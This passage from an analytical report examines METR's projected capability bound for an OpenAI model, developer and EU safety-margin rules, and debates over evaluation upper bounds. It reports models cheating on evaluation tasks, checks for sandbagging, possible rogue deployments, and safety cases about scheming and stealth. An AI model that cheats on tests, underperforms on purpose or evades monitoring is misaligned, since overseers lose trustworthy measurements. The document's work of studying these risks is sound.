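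The result also depends heavily on which period of growth the analyst uses. The table starts from 2 hours 42 minutes, keeps the 60-day shift and applies four of METR's industry-wide doubling times. The last two come from January 2026, when METR (2026) published a revised set of tasks and recalculated the trend.

| Trend | Doubling time | Central projection for the end of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
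| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 5.9 hours |
| Recent trend in METR's original paper | about 4 months | 9.5 hours |
| Since 2024, old tasks | 109 days | 11.1 hours |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 15.2 hours |

The fastest of these trends gives a central projection higher than METR's worst case. METR used only the growth of OpenAI's models, which may have been slower, and the January figures were not available in November. Still, a 97.5th percentile ought to leave more room for a change of that size in the estimated trend.

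### Why 20 hours seemed low enough

METR did not name a time horizon at which either danger would begin. It argued instead that agents with a 50% horizon below 20 hours would fail more than half the time on projects that take an expert longer than that, such as rebuilding a video game by playing it. It expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so agents would also fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks.

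For the first danger, METR reasoned that a tenfold speed-up requires nearly full automation. Even if the AI writes code instantly, the work cannot go ten times as fast if people spend more than 10% of the original time checking and correcting that code. For the second, METR thought an agent would need to be much more reliable to evade the police and fraud investigators. It also treated benchmark results as a rough upper estimate of real-world ability, since agents that solved hour-long programming tasks had made catastrophic errors when asked to stock a vending machine.

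This is a reasonable argument about broad, messy activities, but without a threshold in hours, nobody can say whether 20 hours is far below a dangerous level or just below it. A model can also be very reliable on some tasks near its 50% horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed on another third. If a model with a 20-hour horizon had a similar pattern, it could do about a third of the 20-hour tasks every time.

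### Checks on the starting point

METR ran several checks for errors that could have made the measured horizon too low, tried other agent software, and examined the effect of the token budget.

- **Cheating.** A monitoring program flagged 27 of 385 attempts, and reviewers judged that 14 were real cheating. METR counted those as failures. Counting them as successes raised the horizon to about 3 hours 50 minutes.
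- **Faulty tasks.** METR removed seven tasks that were ambiguous or needed tools the agent lacked, which raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same proportion, about 28%.
- **Both changes together.** The horizon rose to 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours.
- **A composite agent.** METR gave an imaginary agent the best result that any model had achieved on each task. Its horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks.
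- **Longer projects.** GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an early version of it failed all five attempts at each of two projects that METR thought would take a programmer more than 20 hours.
- **Deliberate underperformance.** METR examined 81 records of the model's reasoning and found no sign of it, though it called this evidence weak.

METR concluded that none of these changes would affect its assessment, but they do affect the projection. If the starting horizon is 5 hours 15 minutes and growth is unchanged, the projected horizon rises from 13 hours 25 minutes to about 26 hours, which is above the 20-hour bound. This scenario is deliberately pessimistic, because it counts the model's cheating as success and removes only tasks that the model failed. But a safety margin is meant to cover pessimistic scenarios, and METR published this one for the starting point without extending it to April.

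The composite agent's 10-hour horizon, which METR considered biased upwards, was below the 13 hours 25 minutes that METR was projecting. But the suite had only 14 tasks of 8 hours or more among its 170, so it could hardly have confirmed that a model had exceeded the bound. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), covering September to November, says that frontier models could already complete many of the original tasks and that METR was building longer ones. The five failures at each long project did not make up for the shortage of long tasks, because if the attempts at a project were independent, its success rate could still be as high as 45% (1 − 0.05^(1/5)).

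### What METR took on trust

Some of the projection's assumptions concerned facts that only OpenAI knew. Besides the assurances about elicitation and suppressed capabilities, OpenAI told METR that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It said the measured capabilities fitted the trend expected from its growth in effective training compute, and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. It also said it did not rely on the model for critical safety work or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

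The 60-day shift also depended on OpenAI. METR chose the number before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject, then received confidential information, which readers cannot check, that made it more confident in the 20-hour bound. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR understood the review to be about confidential details and said it had not changed its conclusions in response, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information.

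OpenAI separately concluded that the released model did not reach its High level for AI self-improvement. Only METR's projection covered later models.

### What happened by April 2026

METR measured three newer OpenAI models by 10 April 2026. Secondary reports put two of them well below the bound. Aigazine gives GPT-5.3-Codex a horizon of roughly 6.5 hours, and an AI-generated news item under the byline Smith gives GPT-5.4 about 5.7 hours with cheating counted as failure. Smith also describes a higher score, apparently about 13 hours, which counted cheating as success and would have been just under the bound. Two months after the window closed, METR (2026) reported a standard estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol but did not consider it robust.

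Anthropic's models went further in the same months.

| Model | Developer | METR's 50% horizon | Compared with 13 h 25 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | about 6.5 hours | Below |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | about 5.7 hours | Below |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first estimate | Anthropic | 14 h 30 min | Above |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected | Anthropic | 11 h 59 min | Below |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | at least 16 hours (interval 8.5 to 55) | Above |

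Wikiwand, a copy of Wikipedia, records the first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, as of 21 February. In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and moved Opus 4.6 from above the bound to below it. With only METR's private tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes, so a few public tasks account for much of the result. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The interval for Mythos Preview includes both 13 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours, so even its listing as "above" in the table is uncertain.

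METR made its projection with the old tasks but measured all these models with the revised suite, which also complicates the comparison. The revised suite had 228 tasks, 31 of them 8 hours or longer, but people had been timed on only five of those 31. The change raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. If it had raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by 11% to 55%, the upper bound on the revised tasks would have been about 15 to 21 hours. The "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview falls inside that range.

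METR's upper bound held for the OpenAI models with published figures, under METR's standard scoring. It would not have been a safe bound for the whole industry, and METR never claimed it was. One success is weak evidence for the method, because a limit that holds 97.5% of the time is only 1.2 times as likely to hold in a single test as a limit that holds 80% of the time.

OpenAI's unreleased models are harder to judge. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the report put the longest time horizon of any public model at about 12 hours and judged that the companies' internal models were likely at 16 hours or more. If that was true of OpenAI's model, it had already passed the April projection in March, but outsiders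 cannot tell because METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

These figures allow a rough check on the 60-day shift. Going from 12 to 16 hours takes 0.42 doublings, which is about 37 days at one doubling every 89 days, or 51 days at one every four months. Both fit METR's assumption, but the internal figure is "16 hours or more", so the real lead could have been longer than 60 days.

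The examination is also evidence about whether 20 hours was low enough. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning agents that run without people's knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. This is a lesser danger than the rogue replication METR had considered in November, and is consistent with the earlier judgement. But METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months, which suggests that the margin was not wide.

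### The step that carried the risk

METR's calculation assumed no algorithmic breakthrough or especially large increase in compute, and the largest risk was that this assumption would fail. The 97.5th percentile applies only to futures in which the assumption holds. METR said it could not rule out a break in the trend, but it gave no probability for one.

Even a 10% chance of a break could have tripled the stated 2.5% chance of exceeding the bound. If a break had an even chance of taking OpenAI past the bound, the total chance would be up to 2.5% + 10% × 50% = 7.5%. A break could also take a model far past the bound. If OpenAI's horizon had been doubling every 109 days and the pace had doubled on the day of release, the central projection for the end of April would be 31 hours, even without any error in the starting measurement.

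Choosing the growth rate was the next riskiest step, since it changed the central projection from 5.9 to 15.2 hours. The 60-day shift added much less, about 46% at a doubling time of 109 days. The starting measurement was very uncertain, but METR included most of that uncertainty in the bootstrap. In a January 2026 article published by METR (2026), one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors warned that many people overstate the precision of these measurements. He noted that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, which implies a doubling time of about three and a half months.

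METR hoped that developers would share their plans in future, so that it could judge how likely a break from the trend was and detect one early. OpenAI would know about a much larger training run months in advance, but METR could account for it only if OpenAI disclosed it.

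## How developers and regulators set margins now

METR calculated its six-month bound from measurements, but most developers and regulators set their margins without such a calculation. Some developers retest a model after a set increase in computing power or a set period, and leave a margin for the capabilities it might gain between tests. Some treat a threshold as reached as soon as they cannot rule out that the model has reached it. The EU requires developers to include a margin but lets them choose its size.

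### Buffers between tests

A developer that tests only occasionally needs a margin that covers what its models gain before the next test. If capability grows by a factor g between tests, the developer should act at a warning level of the threshold divided by g. Suppose the threshold is a 50% time horizon of 16 hours and the tests are six months apart. The warning level is 8.8 hours if horizons double every seven months, 5.7 hours if they double every four months, and 3.9 hours if they double every 89 days.

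In September 2023, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish a policy of this kind. The policy described testing models at every fourfold rise in effective compute, or every three months. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computation, so doubling both computation and training efficiency produces a fourfold rise.

Anthropic also wanted a sixfold buffer between the tested model and the threshold. After a fourfold rise, a factor of 1.5 would remain to cover errors in the tests and the time spent running them.

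Anthropic did not fully follow this rule. In October 2024, it disclosed that testers in one domain had not designed their evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer. No available technique could predict such a buffer with confidence, so the testers had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving smoothly with scale, but thought it might need quantitative predictions in future. The assumption of smooth improvement would fail if a skill appeared abruptly during training, as in the small-model experiments on emergence.

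Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in the same month because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine the precise buffer. The company also lengthened the time limit between tests from three months to six, because the shorter limit had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Some of the earlier tests had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers. The longer interval gave testers more time for elicitation but also allowed more capability growth between tests.

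Google DeepMind made a similar change. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, aimed to test models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 revision relied instead on an alert threshold, a warning level at which a model may reach a critical capability before the next round of tests.

| Policy | When the developer retests or reports | Stated distance below the threshold |
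|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Fourfold effective compute or three months | Sixfold effective compute |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Sixfold effective compute and three months of fine-tuning progress | Early-warning tests, no figure |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Fourfold effective compute or six months | "Sufficiently" far, no figure |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for some new models | No figure |

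Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes how the company accounted for what the compute trigger missed. The company had no metric for improvements in fine-tuning and prompting, so it used calendar time instead. Staff informally forecast how much test results would improve before the next round. If a model was just below a threshold, the company's responsible scaling officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold rise. Testers also left headroom in case someone stole or fine-tuned the model after the test, although Anthropic called these effects very difficult to estimate.

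Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has no compute trigger. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

When development speeds up, a developer reaches a compute trigger sooner, but a fixed schedule stays the same. In an example in the 2026 policy, effective compute rises ninefold in a year because computation and efficiency each increase threefold. At that pace, effective compute rises threefold in six months, well within the old sixfold buffer, and reaches a fourfold trigger in 7.6 months. If the pace doubles, effective compute rises 81-fold in a year. It then reaches the fourfold trigger in 3.8 months,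 and a developer who waits six months sees a ninefold rise. Anthropic's extra analyses could catch this if its staff judge the new model significantly more capable.

A Risk Report may also describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. The information could therefore be seven months old just before the next report appears. If time horizons double every four months, they would have grown 3.4-fold in that time.

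### When a threshold cannot be ruled out

Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold. If it could not, it would treat the model as having reached the threshold, add the required safeguards and check whether the model might also reach the next one. Anthropic expected that it might have to do this long before a model was demonstrably close to the first threshold.

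Applying this precautionary rule doesn't require an estimate of growth, because the rule concerns the model that exists on the day of the decision. It does require choosing how much doubt is acceptable, and Anthropic gave no percentage. Model Y in the first section had a 9% chance of being above its threshold, so a company that tolerates a 2% chance would add safeguards and one that tolerates 10% would not, though both could say they were following the rule.

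Developers have applied this approach most often to biological weapons, as several companies did in 2025. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, names three of the models concerned: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. METR suggests presuming that any model with similar scores on biological proxy tests has also reached the threshold, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study with real participants, indicates otherwise. This gives developers a usable warning level based on three uncertain decisions, but nobody knows how large the margin is between that level and real danger.

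OpenAI's 2026 cyber classifications show how much warning the rule can give. In February, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. In August, it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the next level up, and it reached a firm conclusion within 25 days. The warning was useful but short compared with the time a company may need to build new safeguards, so a developer still needs a forecast to know when to start.

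The rule is also harder to apply when the threshold is hard to test. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could rule out that a model had reached either of its two thresholds for automated AI research by showing that the model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. Once models passed this measurable warning level, the company had to test for the thresholds themselves, the lower of which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

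In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon METR put at about 12 hours, had not crossed the lower threshold. But it said that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Crossing the threshold would have required a similar analysis of misaligned models, so Anthropic took one of the precautions without treating the threshold as reached.

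The 2026 policy changes the burden of proof. Under the 2025 rule, failing to show that a model was below the threshold was enough to trigger the safeguards. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated research met "if we determine" that its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI progress has accelerated dramatically. The second condition requires progress to be twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed significantly to the research. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling.

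METR later found that Anthropic's pace on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. A developer that had to rule out a doubling could not do so from that range, but one that has to determine that a doubling occurred could reasonably decide either way. The latter could also object that such easily checked tasks are only part of the overall capability the threshold concerns. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

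Crossing a threshold also commits Anthropic to less than it once did. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The 2026 policy requires a delay only in certain cases, such as when Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic says it can still choose to pause in other cases. It argues that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

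### The margin that the EU requires

Developers can use the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. Signatories divide each main risk into measurable tiers defined by capability, at least one of which their model has not reached. They may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable after including a safety margin. Under Measure 4.1, the margin must allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in:

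- the sources of risk, such as capability gained after the assessment;
- the assessment, such as weak elicitation or the past accuracy of similar assessments;
- the safeguards, which someone may circumvent, deactivate or subvert.

The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't specify its size. The mention of past accuracy is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring data. To follow it properly, a developer would have to compare its earlier assessments with what users later got its models to do.

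The rules on elicitation affect how much the margin has to cover. Testers must match both likely attackers and the way people will use the model, including the tools and software people already use with similar models. They can vary the computation per answer, the scaffolding and the tools, and fine-tune the model. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and there should be enough engineers to find software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

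Matching an attacker's budget could be demanding. For its security rules, the Code describes a non-state attacker as roughly ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The Code does not apply this description to elicitation, but a tester who did could need to match a budget of €1 million, enough for roughly 100,000 runs of 50 million tokens at the price in AISI's cyber tests.

Signatories also carry out lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life. They can define these points by time, training compute, development stage, user access, inference compute or affordances. A trigger based on inference compute would prompt testing when a model improves because users give it more tokens per task, whereas one based on training compute would not. But the Code lists these criteria only as examples, so a developer may justify a schedule that leaves out inference compute.

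Developers must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that explains the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the argument that the model is safe would fail. They must update the report when there is good reason to think that a change, such as new tools or more inference compute, has materially undermined that argument. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market.

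A developer must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months. There are exceptions, for example if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed, or if the developer will release a more capable model within a month. The six-month limit rests on the same assumption as Anthropic's calendar, that growth over six months will fit inside the margin or that the developer will notice if it does not. The Code also requires developers to estimate when their models will exceed the highest risk tier reached so far, and these estimates may be probability distributions. A developer could use the early end of such a distribution to set the margin, but the Code does not require this.

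Some figures for such a calculation already exist. If a developer updates its assessment every six months and time horizons double every four months, the margin needs a factor of 2.8 for growth alone. For errors in the assessment, the developer could use METR's checks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in which treating cheating and faulty tasks pessimistically raised the horizon by a factor of 1.9. Multiplying the two gives about 5.5, so a model measured at 3 hours would need a threshold above 16.5 hours. This margin is rough because the growth rate is a central estimate, the second factor comes from one model, and neither factor allows for failing safeguards.

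The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. An official who wanted to challenge a margin would have to show that it was not "appropriate", which the Code defines by reference to best practice and the state of the art. Developers seldom publish the size of their margins, so there is little published practice to compare one with. They send their full reports to the AI Office and have to publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risk.

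The size of a margin also depends on how much risk a developer will accept, but companies rarely define this. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria and found that every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Companies often described thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. Without a defined tolerance, nobody can say whether a margin should keep the chance of crossing the threshold below 10% or below 0.1%.

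Vague terms are also hard to enforce. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, but Stelling and colleagues find it legally unclear what counts as a violation. Because Anthropic's policy specified a sixfold buffer, the company could report in 2024 that it had fallen short of it. An outsider would find it much harder to show that a developer had not kept its models "sufficiently" far below a threshold.

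## The arguments for and against relying on an upper bound

Developers and regulators set very different safety margins partly because researchers disagree about putting an upper bound on what an AI model can do. Some think a credible bound is impossible. Others think developers don't need one, because a realistic estimate, a stated probability or good safeguards would serve them better.

### Why tests may never give an upper bound

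Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, accept that tests can establish lower bounds, since a model that finds a type of software flaw in a test can certainly find it. They deny that tests can establish upper bounds. Their argument has three premises:

1. An upper bound is a claim about every permitted set-up, meaning every combination of prompt, tools, further training and computing power that people may use. One set-up that takes the model over the threshold refutes the bound.
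2. Testers try only a few set-ups, and a model's failure in those is weak evidence about the rest.
3. No theory covers the set-ups that nobody has tried. Barnett and Thiergart know of no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out a model's best performance.

Their main evidence for the second premise is a test of GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write past the end of a program's reserved memory. The model at first exploited only 5% of those in the benchmark CyberSecEval 2. With new scaffolding from Project Naptime, it exploited 71% with one attempt each and 100% with several, so even a tenfold margin on the first result would have been too small.

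Barnett and Thiergart add that a model can learn from the material in its prompt. A model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task may look safe, yet could learn the missing skills while someone is using it.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that evaluators can certify only what they can distinguish. An evaluator who can't tell a working chemical procedure from a subtly wrong one has to give both the same mark, however well the model is prompted. A more expert evaluator could distinguish more, but would still have some limit.

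The argument against relying on an upper bound is weaker for misuse than for a model that acts on its own. In misuse, testers need to find only the abilities that people could draw out, which Barnett and Thiergart think is possible in principle. A misaligned model might use abilities that no tester discovered.

### Declared conditions and better-equipped testers

The best reply to the first premise is to narrow the claim. A developer can state which tools and how much computing power are permitted, and claim an upper bound that holds only under those conditions. Few safety standards require proof that no dangerous set-up exists. In a comment on *we need a science of evals*, a post by Apollo Research, L Rudolf L observes that aeroplanes are safe because engineers know the conditions they must fly in, design for those conditions and keep the planes within them.

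L Rudolf L also points out that the comparison is weak because a few quantities, such as temperature, pressure and speed, describe most of what matters to an aeroplane, whereas the conditions in which people use language models vary in very many ways. Engineers can also infer what happens between tests. If a wing holds at 10°C and at 20°C, it will almost certainly hold at 15°C. Evaluators can't safely make the same inference about prompts, since an ordinary paraphrase can make a harmful answer far more likely, as it did with Phi-4. A bound for declared conditions therefore still needs a reason to believe that it holds for the untested prompts within them.

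Testers can answer the second premise by giving themselves an advantage. If they use fine-tuning and a version of the model without safety training, and still can't produce the harm, attackers without those aids will probably fail too. Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning but think current tests aren't strong enough to support it. The reasoning depends on the developer keeping the model's weights secure, because a thief would have the same advantages. They expect testers to get more out of a model than amateurs can, but perhaps not more than a state, whose abilities are secret. A state may find it easier to do the work itself than to get a mediocre model to do it, so the possible gap between testers and states matters more as models improve.

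*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that measuring average performance requires a large sample of tasks, but estimating an upper bound does not. Testers can therefore set a few long, realistic tasks and have a person clear away obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a refusal or a website's check for robots. This would be impractical for hundreds of tasks. A small sample is enough when the model succeeds, because one success shows that it can do the task. But a few failures don't rule out a high success rate, as with METR's five failures at each long project.

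### When failing an easier task rules out a harder one

A prerequisite argument is a theoretical response to the third premise. If a dangerous task requires some skill, a model that lacks the skill cannot do the task, however people prompt it. More generally, the model's chance of completing the task can't be higher than its chance of performing the prerequisite skill. Testers therefore need to measure only the prerequisite, which may be safe to test and easy to score.

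*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) applies this to scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The paper treats the ability to reason about scheming as a prerequisite for any harm from a scheming model. A model therefore doesn't pose this danger if it can't reason about scheming at all, or can't do so in deployment, for example because it isn't allowed to write out intermediate steps.

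An upper bound based on how often a model completes a necessary step can stop holding once the model has a tool for that step. Suppose an exploit requires the attacker to work out the exact distance in memory between two pieces of data. A model without tools gets the distance right in 2% of attempts, so testers conclude that its chance of writing a working exploit is at most 2%. If someone then gives the same model a debugger, a program that displays memory and reports the distance, it gets the distance right 99% of the time, and the upper bound rises to 99%.

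The scheming argument has the same weakness. A model that can't plan without writing may be able to plan if given an unmonitored scratchpad. A missing prerequisite therefore supports an upper bound only if no permitted tool, document or helper can supply it.

Some inabilities hold under fixed conditions. *What Lies Beyond Perception* points out that a model has to respond in the same way to two inputs it can't tell apart. If blurring makes two scanned pages identical, no prompt will help the model distinguish them. A sharper scan would, so even this bound depends on the equipment.

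Google DeepMind has published a prerequisite argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company claimed that a misaligned AI would need both the stealth of a top human expert and basic situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm, and used tests to argue that the model lacked at least one of these. Six outside reviewers examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026).

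The reviewers doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in August 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In each case, a bad change passed through ordinary controls without anyone hiding it.

Whether these counter-examples hold depends on what counts as severe. Knight Capital lost about $460 million, which is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. The CrowdStrike failure exceeded it, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. If Google DeepMind meant harm to humanity as a whole, neither accident shows that an AI could cause such harm without stealth.

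The reviewers also found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the two abilities in actual use. Google DeepMind had not specified which tools the model would have or how much context it could accumulate. A model that can read its company's internal documents could learn how the company monitors it, so ordinary access might give it some of the situational awareness it was missing.

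For future models, a prerequisite gives less warning than it seems to, because the dangerous skill can appear at the same time as its prerequisite, though by definition not before it. Barnett and Thiergart describe this problem for precursors. For example, a new way of eliciting performance might improve the precursor and the dangerous skill together.

### The case for central estimates

Even if a credible upper bound exists, using it may lead to worse decisions than a realistic estimate would. Unneeded safeguards have drawbacks, and decision-makers can't tell from a cautious figure how much of it reflects evidence and how much reflects caution. The caution also compounds when an analyst adds more at every step.

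Suppose an analyst multiplies a measured time horizon by three factors, one each for better elicitation, more computing power and growth before the next test. The factors are independent and lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), with the same spread. The analyst sets each at its 95th percentile.

On the logarithmic scale, each factor is then 1.645 standard deviations above its median, so the total is 3 × 1.645 = 4.94 of one factor's standard deviations above its median. But the sum of three independent factors has a standard deviation only √3 = 1.73 times that of one factor, because high and low values partly cancel. The total is therefore 4.94/1.73 = 2.85 of its own standard deviations above the median, near the 99.8th percentile. This gives the analyst about a 0.2% chance of being too low instead of the intended 5%.

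Consider a risk estimate that multiplies three independent, lognormally distributed factors, each with a 95th percentile twice its median. Multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives a result eight times the central estimate, but the actual 95th percentile of the product is only 3.3 times the central estimate. With ten such factors, multiplying the 95th percentiles would give an estimate with about a 1 in 10 million chance of being too low.

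Extra caution can also direct effort to the wrong risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being above the cyber threshold and a 4% chance of being above the biology threshold. For cyber, analysts combine three cautious factors and get an estimate at the 99.8th percentile, which is above the threshold. For biology, they use the 95th percentile without extra factors, and it falls just below the threshold. The developer then adds safeguards against cyberattacks and none for biology, although the model is four times as likely to be above the biology threshold.

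The compounding argument assumes that the factors are independent. If each pair of the three had a correlation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, the stacked result would be near the 98th percentile, and if they were perfectly correlated it would be exactly the 95th. Some correlation is likely, for instance between better tools and more computing power. The calculation also assumes that the analyst knows each factor's 95th percentile and has included every relevant factor. Anyone who had judged GPT-4 Turbo by its first buffer-overflow score would probably have set the elicitation factor far too low, and cautious estimates of the other factors might not have made up for it.

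### How US reactor licensing came to accept best estimates

US nuclear regulators had the same argument in the 1980s. If a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the emergency cooling system has to keep the fuel from overheating. The federal rule, 10 CFR 50.46, requires plant owners to show by calculation that it will. The metal cladding around the fuel must stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), and no more than 17% of it may oxidise.

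Until 1988, reactor owners had to use the deliberately pessimistic methods in Appendix K to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulations. One is to assume that the reactor has been running at 102% of its licensed power, in case the instruments read low (NRC, 1999).

In the Federal Register (1988), the NRC explained why it was adding a second method. Research since 1974 had shown that real cladding temperatures would be much lower than Appendix K predicted. The old calculations restricted some plants unnecessarily, which raised the cost of electricity. They also didn't describe what would happen in an accident, so engineers who relied on them might choose worse cooling systems and operating procedures.

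The new method lets owners calculate the accident realistically if they estimate the uncertainty and show a high probability of staying within the limits. The NRC considered the 95th percentile high enough, and analysts can estimate it with Wilks's rule. The NRC kept the temperature and oxidation limits, which are themselves conservative. It also let owners keep using Appendix K indefinitely, reasoning that large pipe breaks are so improbable that the choice of method would hardly affect the public's risk. Around 2000, the NRC reported that most evaluations still used Appendix K. The appendix was still in the regulations in August 2026, according to the eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*.

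One commenter on the NRC's 1987 proposal called it illegal because it rested only on saving money, and saw nothing wrong with large conservatisms. The NRC replied that safety factors exist to cover uncertainty and should change as uncertainty falls. It added that keeping an unnecessary margin can use up resources that would do more for safety elsewhere.

The NRC had also found that a pessimistic method can contain an optimistic part. Under some conditions, one of the formulas that Appendix K allowed overestimated how well the fuel would cool. The NRC removed the formula from the approved list but let owners keep it in models it had already approved, because comparisons with its own realistic computer codes showed that those models were still very cautious overall. It couldn't have known that without a realistic estimate. Owners lost this exemption if they changed a model in a way that lowered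 the calculated temperature by 50°F or more.

The rule on reporting errors is also worth copying. If corrections to a model add up to more than 50°F, the owner must report them within 30 days, and corrections in opposite directions don't cancel out. Likewise, a test suite whose score rises 8 points after one correction and falls 7 after another has moved 15 points in total, so readers should trust it less than the net change of one point suggests.

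This history counts against using best estimates for AI now. The NRC relied on pessimistic methods in 1974, when it knew little, and relaxed them in 1988, after years of experiments that included a full-scale test showing more margin than smaller tests had indicated. AI evaluators have no comparable body of experiments on elicitation, so their position is closer to that of reactor engineers in 1974.

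Reactor rules are still moving away from fixed pessimistic assumptions. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that in July 2026 the NRC proposed letting applicants offer alternatives to many fixed numerical limits, with a final rule expected around the turn of the year. A presidential order had required the agency to rewrite its regulations, so the proposal is weaker evidence of a change in engineering knowledge than the 1988 rule was.

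### Stating the chance of being wrong

A developer can also publish the exceedance probability, as the National Academies recommended for extreme rainfall. One participant in the discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* distinguishes strict guarantees, which would hold even against future elicitation techniques, from probabilistic predictions. To make a probabilistic prediction, evaluators would estimate a distribution of capability and act if, for example, its 95% upper limit crossed an agreed threshold.

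Apollo Research's post similarly suggests that evaluators in a mature field could say that a bad outcome is "less likely than 1 in 10000" under normal conditions of use. That figure is useful for judging the risk of accidents, but it doesn't cover attackers who search for abnormal conditions.

A stated probability lets a developer compare dangers on one scale, which avoids the mistake in the cyber and biology example. Outsiders can also check it against results over time. But the number is hard to justify. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case tried to weigh its evidence by asking how much more likely each result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They decided not to publish figures because the inputs were highly subjective and the evidence overlapped.

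Kaur suggests limiting how much confidence developers may claim. If each type of evidence had a ceiling on how far it could shift belief, a safety case that claimed more confidence than its evidence could jointly support would be unsound. Suppose a clean benchmark can cut the odds that a model is dangerous by at most a factor of 5, and a failed campaign by an expert team can cut them by at most a factor of 9. If the two are independent, together they can cut the odds by at most a factor of 45. Starting from even odds, the chance that the model is dangerous would fall to about 2.2% at best, so a claim of 0.1% would be unsupported.

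Someone who began at 10% would end at about 0.25%, so the starting belief matters as much as the tests. The two results are also unlikely to be independent, since a model that hides a skill would make both misleading. Kaur has not worked out how to combine ceilings for different kinds of evidence, and she is not confident that the idea would work in real safety cases.

### Relying on safeguards instead

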